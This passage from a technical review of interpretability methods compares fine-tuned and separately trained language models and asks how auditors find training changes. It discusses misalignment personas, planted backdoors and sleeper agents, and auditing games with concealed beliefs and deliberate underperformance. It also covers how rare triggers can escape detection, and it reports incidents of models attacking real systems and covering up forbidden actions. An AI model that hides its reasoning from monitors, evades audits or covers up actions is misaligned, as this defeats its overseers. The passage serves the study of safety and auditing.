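where f_i is a latent's strength and d_i is its decoder vector for that model. A latent that belongs to A has no connection to B, so errors in reconstructing B cannot push it towards becoming shared.

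This design gives each model about 6,550 exclusive latents regardless of how many differences exist, so the count cannot show whether the difference is concentrated. It is more useful to examine what the latents represent and whether they affect behaviour.

One of Qwen's exclusive latents controlled how closely it aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Adding the latent produced an answer resembling propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful one. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

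In GPT-OSS, the researchers found a latent for copyright refusals, a difference they had not known about. Adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they subtracted it, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly made up the content.

### Testing whether a feature belongs to one model

To check that a latent was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated its direction into the other model with a linear map trained separately from the crosscoder. They then steered both models and had a judge model rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. All the political latents and the copyright latent scored the maximum of 5. In another test on 30 prompts, the main political latents had strong effects in their own models and almost none in the other.

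A score of 5 can also mean that the linear map failed. One latent with this score made Llama describe a resort on a floating island, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user", though Qwen can presumably represent islands. Random samples of latents with the maximum score included latents for hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and for marriage customs and software installation in Qwen. The researchers acknowledge this limit and claim only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to the direction, not that it lacks the concept.

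The list of exclusive latents overstates how much the two models differ, because most of these latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. About 5,100 of Qwen's and 4,100 of Llama's were active and interpretable, and a language model flagged 251 and 351 of these, respectively, as worth investigating. The great majority of the flagged latents concerned general topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. For example, both models had supposedly exclusive latents for attempts to bypass safety rules, even though they refuse such requests in similar ways.

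The list may be missing other latents. In three runs with different random seeds, the main latent for Chinese politics appeared every time, the one for American exceptionalism appeared twice, and several narrower ones appeared only once. Each run seems to find a different sample from a larger set of small differences.

Ranking latents by relative norm also works poorly here. In a standard crosscoder trained on the same pair, the closest match to the Chinese politics latent was a broader latent for authoritarian governments. It ranked 1,898th, so an analyst who examined only the top three latents would have missed it.

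Separately trained models also have a lot in common. The researchers extracted directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour from Llama without using the crosscoder. They translated each direction into Qwen by averaging the ten shared latents most similar to it, and the translated directions produced similar behaviour in Qwen. No direction closely matched a single latent (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so each behaviour seems to combine several features that both models have.

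These comparisons do not isolate the effect of separate pre-training, because all four models had also gone through further training. The political and copyright latents may come from that later training, and Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say where they came from.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) isolated the effect of architecture by training two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many smaller networks. Both used the same number of parameters per token.

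Their best crosscoder assigned 910 latents to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 to the dense model and 18,940 to both. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer features of its own than the dense model does, and that these features are more specialised.

The numbers do not reflect a sharp division between exclusive and shared latents. The cut-offs for relative norm were 0.3 and 0.7, so a latent could count as exclusive to one model even if its decoder for the other was 60 percent as long. The latents also did not form the three separate clusters that researchers have seen when comparing base and fine-tuned models.

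With a standard crosscoder, many "shared" latents had decoders pointing in unrelated directions in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. But separately trained models have no common set of axes, so we should expect unrelated directions even for the same concept.

The correction for the supposed overestimate required a group of latents to have the same direction in both models. This constraint makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version but is strange for models trained separately. It may be why the settings that worked for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions here.

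The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model also fired more often than the shared ones, whereas specialised latents would be expected to fire less often. They may combine several unrelated concepts, as exclusive latents did in Anthropic's experiments with crowded dictionaries. Chaudhari and colleagues leave what the latents represent to future work.

Differences appear less concentrated when the training that produced them is broader, but the methods used to measure them also vary from case to case. Only the average-difference method has been applied to all three of narrow, domain and chat training. The table gives the finding for each type of difference and how much confidence the evidence supports.

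| Type of difference | Concentration found | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning on uniform data | A constant shift that reveals the topic, and about one to six latents that steer the behaviour | Average activation differences; Delta-Crosscoder | High for the shift; moderate for the short list of latents |
| Narrow fine-tuning with unrelated data mixed in | A much weaker constant shift; number of features unknown | Average activation differences | Moderate for the weaker shift, from three small models |
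| Fine-tuning for a domain | A faint constant shift | Average activation differences | Low, from one image-and-text model that the agent could test only with text |
| Chat training | Many latents contribute, with much of the change at template and early response tokens | Crosscoders, diff-SAEs and average activation differences | Moderate, with the most detailed evidence from one small Gemma model |
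| Separate training by different developers | A few latents with distinctive effects on behaviour among thousands of exclusive ones | Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Moderate for the main political latents; low for the total number of differences |
| Mixture-of-experts and dense architectures | Thousands of latents classed as exclusive | Crosscoder with designated shared latents | Low, from very small models and latents of unknown meaning |

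## Whether a feature that controls a behaviour accounts for the whole difference

Much of the evidence for a concentrated change comes from experiments in which steering one feature starts or stops a behaviour. A feature can control a behaviour and still be a small part of what training changed, so researchers may be wrong to conclude from these experiments that the feature is the whole change.

Steering and ablation can provide evidence that a feature controls a behaviour, but neither shows that the feature accounts for everything that changed in fine-tuning. If adding the feature to the base model (steering) produces the behaviour, that is evidence that the feature is sufficient to induce it. If removing the feature from the fine-tuned model (ablation) stops the behaviour, that is evidence that the feature is necessary to sustain it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that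 both results hold only under the conditions tested. The feature accounts for the whole difference only if undoing the change in it would turn the fine-tuned model back into the base model.

### Ten features that each look like the controller

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the strengths of ten features add up to more than 5. All ten start at 0, and fine-tuning raises each to 0.6, for a total of 6. The table compares this model with one in which fine-tuning raises a single feature from 0 to 6.

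| Test on one feature | Ten features at 0.6 | One feature at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1.5 from the fine-tuned model | 4.5, misbehaviour stops | 4.5, misbehaviour stops |
| Add 6 to the base model | 6, misbehaviour starts | 6, misbehaviour starts |
| Remove only what training added | 5.4, misbehaviour continues | 0, misbehaviour stops |

The two steering tests give the same results in both models. A researcher who tried them on each of the ten features would find that every one appears to control the behaviour, although each accounts for only a tenth of the change. The results are misleading because the tests change a feature much more than training did. Training changed each of the ten features by 0.6, whereas the tests subtract 1.5, which is two and a half times as much, or add 6, which is ten times as much. Adding only 0.6 to one of them in the base model would have no visible effect.

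Removing what training added distinguishes the two models, but it doesn't measure a feature's share of the difference either. Removing one of the ten features has no effect on the behaviour, but removing any two stops it because the total falls to 4.8.

### One persona direction, several tests

Adding the persona directions that Nadaf studied induced more misalignment than fine-tuning did, but removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment (95 percent confidence interval, 17 to 52 percent). Nadaf concludes that misalignment cannot form without these directions, but that they account for only about a third of it afterwards. The rest could come from other features, or the removal may have been too weak.

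Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a larger effect in Qwen2.5-32B after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. When they removed the model's own mean-difference direction between misaligned and aligned answers from a band of layers, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 21.4 to 9.8 percent. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22 percent. Removing the mean-difference direction from every layer lowered the rate to 3.1 percent but also made the answers less coherent. How necessary a direction seems can therefore depend on how many layers it is removed from.

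They also rebuilt the model with only the strongest directions of its weight change. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more directions, until it nearly matched the full model's. They infer that the weight change behind the misalignment is spread across many directions, even though one direction in the activations controls at least half of the behaviour.

Drake and Eberstadt distinguish a direction that can induce misalignment in a finished model from one that can install it during training. When they steered a 7B model towards the persona direction while training it on insecure code, it became no more misaligned than when they steered it towards a random direction. Steering a model away from the persona direction during training on bad medical advice unexpectedly raised misaligned answers from 24 to 50 percent, averaged over three training runs, while steering away from random directions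 left them at or below the usual rate. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the optimizer compensated for the steering by pushing harder along the persona direction.

### Attribution and the top hundred latents

Steering shows what a latent can do at a strength the researchers choose. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) wanted to estimate what each latent had done at its actual strength. The original persona study ranked latents by how much their activation had increased, but those with the largest increases may not cause the behaviour.

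They define a latent's attribution at one token as

δ = −(g · d) ((a − ā) · d),

where a is the model's activation, ā is its average over many prompts and d is the latent's decoder direction. The gradient g gives the rate at which the loss on a particular completion changes with a, and the loss is higher when the completion is less probable. The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along d returned to its average. For example, if g · d = −0.2, and the activation along d is 3 compared with an average of 1, then δ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Returning to the average would make the completion about a third less probable.

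The researchers average δ over the tokens of a prompt. They then subtract the attribution for a well-behaved completion of the same prompt, so that latents involved in both completions mostly cancel.

In the ten-feature example, attribution gives each feature a tenth of the total if the model moves smoothly from good behaviour to bad. If the switch at 5 is abrupt, small changes around 6 make no difference, so the gradient is zero and so is every feature's attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that the approximation is poor on such plateaus.

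They first applied the method to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They steered with each of the 100 latents that had the largest difference in attribution. Many could make the misaligned model behave better or a separate, aligned model behave worse, and their effects were larger than the typical range for random latents. Fewer of the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models could control behaviour in this way.

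We would expect this if many features each contributed to the misalignment. Researchers also tied refusal first to a single direction and later to several. But many latents can control a behaviour without being separate features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) points out that steering along one latent also moves the activations along others that point in similar directions. If two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 6 along one adds 3 along the other, so both could work through the same feature.

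### One latent that steers two faults

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also studied a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. Across 148 pairs of answers, the latent with the largest attribution difference was the same one as in the misaligned health model. It activates most strongly on long, emotionally charged political writing and promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and they named it the "provocative" feature. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, in each case more than any other latent they tested.

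The same result makes it unlikely that this latent accounts for the whole change in either model. If it did, the two models should have had much the same fault. Their faults differ, so other features probably determine which fault each one has. Steering with the latent also produces aggressive and incendiary text, which a judge may score as misaligned even if it differs from what the fine-tuned model would have written.

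### An assistant latent that falls

Most searches for a controlling feature focus on those that training has strengthened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* instead examines the 1,000 latents in GPT-4o whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. Adding some of them back made the misaligned models behave well again. Several of the ten most effective were related to giving advice or answering questions.

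Restoring the latent that had fallen most improved behaviour the most. Doing so brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1 percent in all the misaligned models, whereas the other latents that improved behaviour also made answers less coherent. This latent is especially active on the token that opens the assistant's turn, and OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

Subtracting many of the assistant latents from the original model did little to make it misaligned, while the malicious persona latents could steer it towards or away from misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the malicious latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protection against it. For example, suppose a model misbehaves when malice minus assistant strength exceeds 5. Training raises malice from 0 to 6 and lowers assistant strength from 2 to 0, so the score rises from −2 to 6.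 Restoring the assistant feature lowers the score to 4, which stops the misbehaviour even though that feature accounts for only a quarter of the total change of 8. Removing the feature from the original model raises the score only to 0, which is too low to cause misbehaviour.

OpenAI steered at a fixed strength instead of restoring exactly what training had removed, so its experiment does not measure how much of the difference the latent accounts for. Nadaf found that the persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B overlapped considerably with an assistant direction (cosine similarity 0.565). Training still produced no misalignment when only the part of the persona directions outside the assistant direction was removed during training, so the assistant role cannot be the only feature involved in that model.

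Li and colleagues found that ablating a direction from insecure code made a model trained on medical advice more misaligned. A protective feature might also explain this result. If the direction included something that limited the medical model's misalignment, removing it would have this effect.

### Different interventions with the same effect

A small set of components that switches on a behaviour may be only one of many sets that can do so. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons that make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French or naming a country's capital. They studied differences between prompts rather than between models, but in both cases researchers would be inferring where a behaviour is located from which components control it.

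Researchers compared each neuron's activation on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none, considering only neurons in the outputs of attention heads. They estimated which neurons, if changed, would most increase the probability of the correct answer, then repeatedly adjusted which neurons to change and how strongly to change each one. Changing 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1 percent of those considered, raised average accuracy on prompts without examples to between 86 and 98 percent, depending on the model and type of task. In Qwen3-8B, 4 to 32 neurons were often enough.

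The selected neurons were in many attention heads, mainly in the middle and later layers. But when Ernst and colleagues allowed changes in only one layer, a third of the way through the model, 64 neurons could still switch on the tasks. With fewer neurons, the sets spread across layers worked much better. Two largely different sets of neurons can therefore produce the same behaviour, so neither is its sole location.

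The neurons also interacted. The best strength for one depended on the strength of another, and some neurons with the highest predicted benefit made the correct answer less likely. Such interactions can make it impossible to divide a change among features. If a behaviour depends on the product of two features, and training raises both from 0 to 2, the product rises to 4. Removing either feature eliminates all 4, so each seems responsible for 100 percent of the change.

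Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason why steering does not identify a unique direction. If later layers do not use some part of an activation, changing that part of a steering vector does not change the output. For example, if those layers use only the first coordinate, the vectors (1,3) and (1,−3) have identical effects, even though their cosine similarity is −0.8.

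In experiments on a Llama and a Qwen model, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector hardly changed its effect on traits such as politeness. Vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted by two methods also produced similar scores, although some pointed in partly opposite directions. This evidence is weaker than the mathematical argument because a vector of length 1 may be small compared with the steering vector, and two vectors would also produce similar scores if neither had much effect.

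A single steering direction can also combine many latents. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), which covers five traits including autonomy and persistence, 48 to 113 latents accounted for half of a direction's squared length, depending on the trait, and 315 to 595 accounted for 95 percent. The five directions were nearly perpendicular but led to similar behaviour.

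Failing to steer a behaviour with a feature is also inconclusive. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, argues that an edit at a precisely located site works only if the rest of the network responds in a compatible way. Training could therefore have changed a feature even if researchers cannot use it to control the behaviour.

### Self-repair after ablation

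Ablation can make a feature look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect for individual attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in models of several sizes and families, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Some of it came from normalization, which rescales the activations that remain.

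*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-studied example in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. Mary's lead over John is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads reduces it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate.

A backup head that is inactive in the intact model can look exactly like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of removing a head grows after the three main heads have been removed. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

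*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes the idea that other components react when one is removed. Suppose a component adds 1 to a score and a later one always subtracts 0.7 times that amount, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The later component is still subtracting 0.7 times whatever the first one adds, but the small drop makes it look as if the model has repaired the other 0.7.

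Researchers studied true-or-false judgements in four models. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the judgement. The researchers gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the change in the signal, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. If a backup had switched on only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. The experiments covered only judgements expressed in a single token, so the result may not extend to longer answers.

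A behaviour that survives an ablation may still depend mainly on one feature. Suppose a misbehaviour stops when its total strength falls below 5. In one model, ten features each supply 0.6, so removing one leaves 5.4. In another, a single feature supplies 6, but if researchers remove that feature, a backup supplies 5.4. The misbehaviour continues at the same strength in both models, but researchers can tell them apart by removing features in pairs. Removing any two of the ten equal features lowers the total to 4.8 and stops the misbehaviour, while in the second model only removing the main feature and its backup together stops it.

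Changing several features together can also reveal effects that changing one at a time does not. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), jointly suppressing three features related to philosophy of mind removed the content of the model's answers but left their template intact. Suppressing each feature alone did not reveal this role, and suppressing comparable sets of three other features damaged the answers in a different way.

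### The case for a reliable lever

Defenders of the concentrated view can accept that a controlling feature accounts for only part of the change. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving malicious answers may not need to know everything else that training altered. If restoring the assistant latent keeps misaligned answers below 1 percent without making the model incoherent, restoring it is useful however much of the change the latent accounts for. Many of the other changes may be harmless, or may be part of skills the training was meant to teach.

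This defence depends on the feature working beyond the case in which researchers found it. OpenAI's assistant latent worked in every misaligned model tested, but these were all versions of GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment in their medical model by removing that model's own persona direction, but removing the direction from a model trained on insecure code did not reduce misalignment. A feature that controls one behaviour may also leave others unchanged. For example, the toxic persona latent produced illegal advice in GPT-4o but none of the factual errors that the fine-tuned models made.

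## What each pattern means for auditing a model

Someone who wants to stop one known misbehaviour may need only one feature that controls it. An auditor checking a new model version usually doesn't know which misbehaviour to look for. One reliable marker is enough to show that the version has changed for the worse, but ruling that out requires checking every change that could do harm. For example, the toxic persona latent gave early warning of misalignment in GPT-4o, but a low reading on it would not have ruled out factual errors, which it does not control.

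### Noticing a change and describing it

An auditor wants to know whether two versions of a model differ more than harmless training would make them differ. Suppose the auditor measures how much each of 10,000 latents has shifted, and divides each shift by the amount that latent typically varies between harmless training runs. If the latents vary independently, the squares of these scaled shifts add up to about 10,000 for a harmless run, give or take 141, and the largest scaled shift is about 4. The table shows the effect of adding a harmful change.

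| Measurement | Harmless run | Every latent shifts by 0.5 | One latent shifts by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared shifts | 10,000 ± 141 | about 12,500 | about 10,100 |
| Largest single shift | about 4 | a little over 4 | about 10 |

The diffuse change is clear in the sum, but no single latent stands out. An auditor who read the top 40 latents on the list would mostly learn which ones had varied by chance, so a diffuse change can be easy to notice but hard to describe. The concentrated change is obvious in the list but barely affects the sum. An auditor who takes only one of these measurements could therefore miss a large change that the other would reveal.

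A small diffuse change can escape both. If every latent shifts by 0.1, the sum rises only to 10,100. The auditor could still detect it if they knew its pattern in advance, perhaps from an earlier model that went wrong. Adding up 10,000 shifts of 0.1 in the expected directions gives 1,000, while chance alone would typically give about 100 in either direction.

Real latents do not vary independently, so an auditor would need actual harmless runs for comparison. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) includes a placebo control among its ten requirements for explaining a shift in a model's behaviour. This control separates the effect of an intervention from the general drift that any training causes. For a new chat model, it could mean training the old version for the same number of steps on neutral data and repeating the comparison.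 The control matters because drift can be large. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B in separate runs on the same examples, any two runs were more than half as far from each other as from the base model.

### An audit under each pattern

Whichever pattern holds, an auditor would naturally compare the new version of a model with the one it replaces, using the same text for both. The pattern affects which text to use and how much the auditor has to read.

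If the change is concentrated in a few features, the auditor can rank latents by how specific they are to the new model, inspect the top ones and steer both models with any that look suspicious. Ordinary web text may be enough to reveal the constant shift that narrow training leaves. For chat training, the text should include conversations in the official template, with answers generated by both models.

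However many top-ranked latents an auditor reads, one that matters can rank lower, as the closest match to Qwen's Chinese politics latent did in a standard crosscoder. The auditor could also read a random sample of the rest. If none of 300 randomly chosen latents matters, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the others do. But 1 percent of the four to five thousand exclusive latents in Claude 3 Sonnet is still 40 to 50 latents. The calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognise a latent that matters.

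If the change is spread across many features, an auditor can read a random sample of latents to see which subjects it affects, but reading more of them is unlikely to explain the new behaviour. It makes more sense to measure combined effects, such as shifts along known directions for malice or refusal, changes in next-token predictions, and results on behavioural tests. The text used for these measurements should resemble the model's intended use, because many small shifts may add up differently in a medical conversation than in a programming task. If the measurements show no change, the model may still have changed in ways the auditor did not measure.

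If training has changed when old features are active, a list of new latents may be empty even though behaviour has changed, as happened with the SimPO version of Gemma. The auditor should then compare how strongly each shared latent fires in the two versions on different kinds of text. The choice of text is critical because a feature with a new trigger looks unchanged on text without that trigger. If the trigger occurs in one document out of 100,000, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. The auditor would need about 300,000 documents for a 95 percent chance.

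### Estimating coverage from the KL gap

The KL gap recovered gives a rough idea of how much of a change an auditor has covered. Because the gap grows roughly with the square of the distance between predictions, latents that close a share s of it leave a share of the distance of about

√(1 − s).

In the small diff-SAE that Dumas and colleagues trained on Gemma, the most chat-specific latents closed 37 percent of the gap. The fraction of the distance that remains is the square root of the fraction of the gap that remains, so these latents left √0.63, or 79 percent, of the distance. The whole dictionary closed 82 percent of the gap and left √0.18, or 42 percent, of the distance. An auditor who understood every latent in the dictionary would still have about two fifths of the distance to explain.

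The gap is also an average over the test text, so rare behaviour hardly affects it. Suppose the average gap is 0.5 per token, and a hidden trigger affects one token in 100,000 but causes a divergence of 5 there. The trigger contributes 0.00005 to the average, or 0.01 percent of the gap, so a dictionary that recovered 99.9 percent could miss the trigger completely. A high recovery figure can therefore support claims about the model's usual behaviour without ruling out a backdoor.

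Comparing the results of two separate tools can provide another estimate of how many changes an audit has missed. If one tool finds 20 changes, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the first tool found two thirds of the second tool's changes. If it also found two thirds of all changes, there are about 30 in total, and the two tools together have missed about five. Ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures in the same way. Both tools seem likely to find the same conspicuous changes, which would make the estimate too low.

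### Tests with known answers

In a real audit, nobody knows how many changes to look for. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one group plants something in a model and another group looks for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The researchers then trained the model to conceal these beliefs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not all the auditing teams succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

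It is also hard to clear a harmless model. Kocher and colleagues describe another game in which auditors received two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three harmless decoys. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, so they failed to clear at least two of the decoys. They would have classified three correctly by declaring all five harmless.

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues used stage-wise diffing to study a sleeper agent, a model with a planted backdoor. They adapted a base model's dictionary to the sleeper agent and to its training text in separate steps, then repeated the process in the opposite order. This helps separate the effects of the model's training from the effects of the new text on the dictionary. A latent whose direction rotates when the model changes, and not just when the text does, may be involved in the backdoor. An auditor needs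 text that contains the trigger to use this method.

Kumar provides the most direct comparison of feature dictionaries on a backdoor. A diff-SAE isolated the planted 2024 trigger, but a crosscoder did not. The diff-SAE's best latent scored between 0.39 and 0.40, close to the maximum possible, at all four layers tested and after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A dictionary of 3,840 latents did nearly as well as one of 30,720. These results fit Kumar's suggestion that the backdoor shifts the activations in a consistent direction, although the whole difference between the two models was only about 0.6 to 5 percent of the variance in the activations.

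The crosscoder had some success in the fully fine-tuned model, where its best latent at the last of the four layers scored 0.235, and 62 percent of the samples that latent flagged contained the trigger. Kumar tested only crosscoders with an L1 penalty and acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

Detection was easier in this test than it would be in an audit, for two reasons. First, Kumar found the best latent by checking every latent against labels showing which samples contained the trigger. An auditor would not have those labels and would have to read through thousands of latents to pick the right one. Second, 20 percent of the samples contained the trigger, which helps explain why the diff-SAE's best latent raised no false alarms. The test always flags the top 5 percent of samples, so if only 1 percent of samples contained the trigger, there would be at least four false alarms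 for every correct detection. The experiment shows that a diff-SAE can represent a backdoor with one latent, but it did not test whether an auditor would find that latent.

### Comparing outputs without a dictionary

Some methods skip features and compare the models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Aranguri and McGrath proposed amplifying the difference in 2025. At each step, their method generates text from

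ℓ_new + α(ℓ_new − ℓ_old),

where ℓ_new and ℓ_old are the two versions' logits and α sets the strength. Suppose a harmful answer depends on one token, which the old version would choose once in a million times and the new version once in 10,000. Training has multiplied the odds by about 100. With α = 1, amplification multiplies them by 100 again, so the harmful answer appears about once in 100 attempts. The auditor now needs about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, instead of 30,000.

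Amplification exaggerates the whole change at once, so it doesn't matter whether the change involves one feature or thousands. But it also exaggerates harmless changes, and the text becomes incoherent if the amplification strength α is too high. Kocher and colleagues point out that some relevant tokens may remain too unlikely to appear even at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent.

Diff Mining avoids generating text. It runs both models on the same 1,000 samples of web text and examines the first 30 positions of each sample. At each position, it finds the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and reports the 100 most frequent.

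Diff Mining can reveal changes that are hard to see in ordinary output. If training raises a token's logit by 3, the token's odds increase about 20 times, so a probability of one in a million becomes about 20 in a million. Sampling one token at each of the 30,000 positions would produce that token 0.6 times on average, but Diff Mining could count it at every position.

Kocher and colleagues applied the method to an open copy of Anthropic's auditing game, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The reported tokens related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs. They included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. Variants of "AI" ranked near the top, a clue to the beliefs' common theme. This is impressive for a single pass with no targeted questions, but up to two thirds of the beliefs had no related token in the report. An audit can therefore detect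 some of the false beliefs in a model and still miss many others.

The tokens can point to a belief but don't fully describe it. "Population" relates to a belief that reward models want a country's population in parentheses, which nobody could infer from the word alone. "Math" and "Tech" are so general that they are easy to match to a belief only with the list of answers. The tokens also depend on the text used. Spanish and multilingual samples produced colour words, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, and school math problems produced tokens related to a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

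A variant of the method is meant to separate several changes. It arranges the largest logit increases in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximates M as the product of two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries. Each row of H is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together. In a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly contained words related to code. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments, which came from headings in the training documents. The analyst chooses the number of groups, five in this case, so it doesn't measure how many changes training made.

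### Whether output methods beat feature methods

Diff Mining clearly outperformed the average activation differences that Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave to their auditing agent. The main weakness of activation differences had been training data that mixed fine-tuning text with ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues tested such mixtures with the same kind of agent, adding up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and the agent identified the training topic better when using it.

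That comparison did not include a crosscoder or a diff-SAE, and Kumar's comparison of those two did not include an output method. The experiments also used different models and scores, so their results cannot be combined into a ranking. A fairer test would run Diff Mining, a diff-SAE and Delta-Crosscoder on the same models, such as the 56 in AuditBench, with the same agent and time limit.

Each approach probably misses some kinds of change. Diff Mining should work best when a change promotes recognisable words in many contexts. It could miss a tendency to agree with the user, which may have no characteristic vocabulary, or a change that promotes different words in every context, which would not accumulate in the count. A dictionary of latents could represent either, but only if it includes the right latent and somebody examines that latent. Output methods also take less compute and need no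 access to activations, though Diff Mining does need logits for the full vocabulary and a tokenizer that both models share. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in an audit, which seems reasonable given how little compute it takes.

### What laboratories do now

Anthropic has used logit-difference amplification on a released model. Its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Kocher and colleagues cite, has a section on the method.

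More recently, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One priority is white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations for misaligned thinking that the model does not write down. This has become more urgent because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

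The team also investigates the causes of known incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Monitoring and investigating known incidents are both easier than tasks that require a complete list of what training changed. A monitor needs a reliable marker, and an investigator already knows which behaviour to explain.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would work directly on practical problems and judge its progress by experiment, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls a case where ambitious reverse engineering was almost useless, but subtracting one prompt's activations from another's worked. Simple tools like this suit an auditor who is looking for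 a marker, but they give little reason to believe that nothing else has changed.

Laboratories rely heavily on behavioural tests to judge a whole version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares the new model with earlier ones on hacking, biology, research ability and responses to harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 throughout the internal hacking tests, while the results on harmlessness were mixed. These tests can detect a change spread across many features without anyone identifying those features, but they cover only the behaviours their designers chose.

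Regulators may want more than test scores. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that rules in the European Union, some US states and China are converging on a requirement to document what changed when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. A provider could meet such a requirement with a list of features if the change were concentrated, but would have to document combined effects and state how much remained unexplained if it were diffuse. Anthropic took a similar approach to uncertainty in its September assessment, raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less sure how its models behave.

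## What each pattern means for editing a model

Someone editing a model wants to remove one known behaviour without changing others. If a few features produce the behaviour, suppressing them should remove it with little effect on anything else. If many small changes produce it, suppressing a short list of features will leave part of it in place, and an edit strong enough to remove all of it will probably disturb other behaviour. If training made an existing feature activate in new contexts, suppressing that feature also disables its legitimate uses. For example, a model that can no longer represent malice may stop giving malicious advice but may also write less convincing villains.

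All of this assumes that knowing where a model stores something helps an editor decide where to change it. An influential test on individual facts found almost no link between where a fact was stored and where editing it worked best.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

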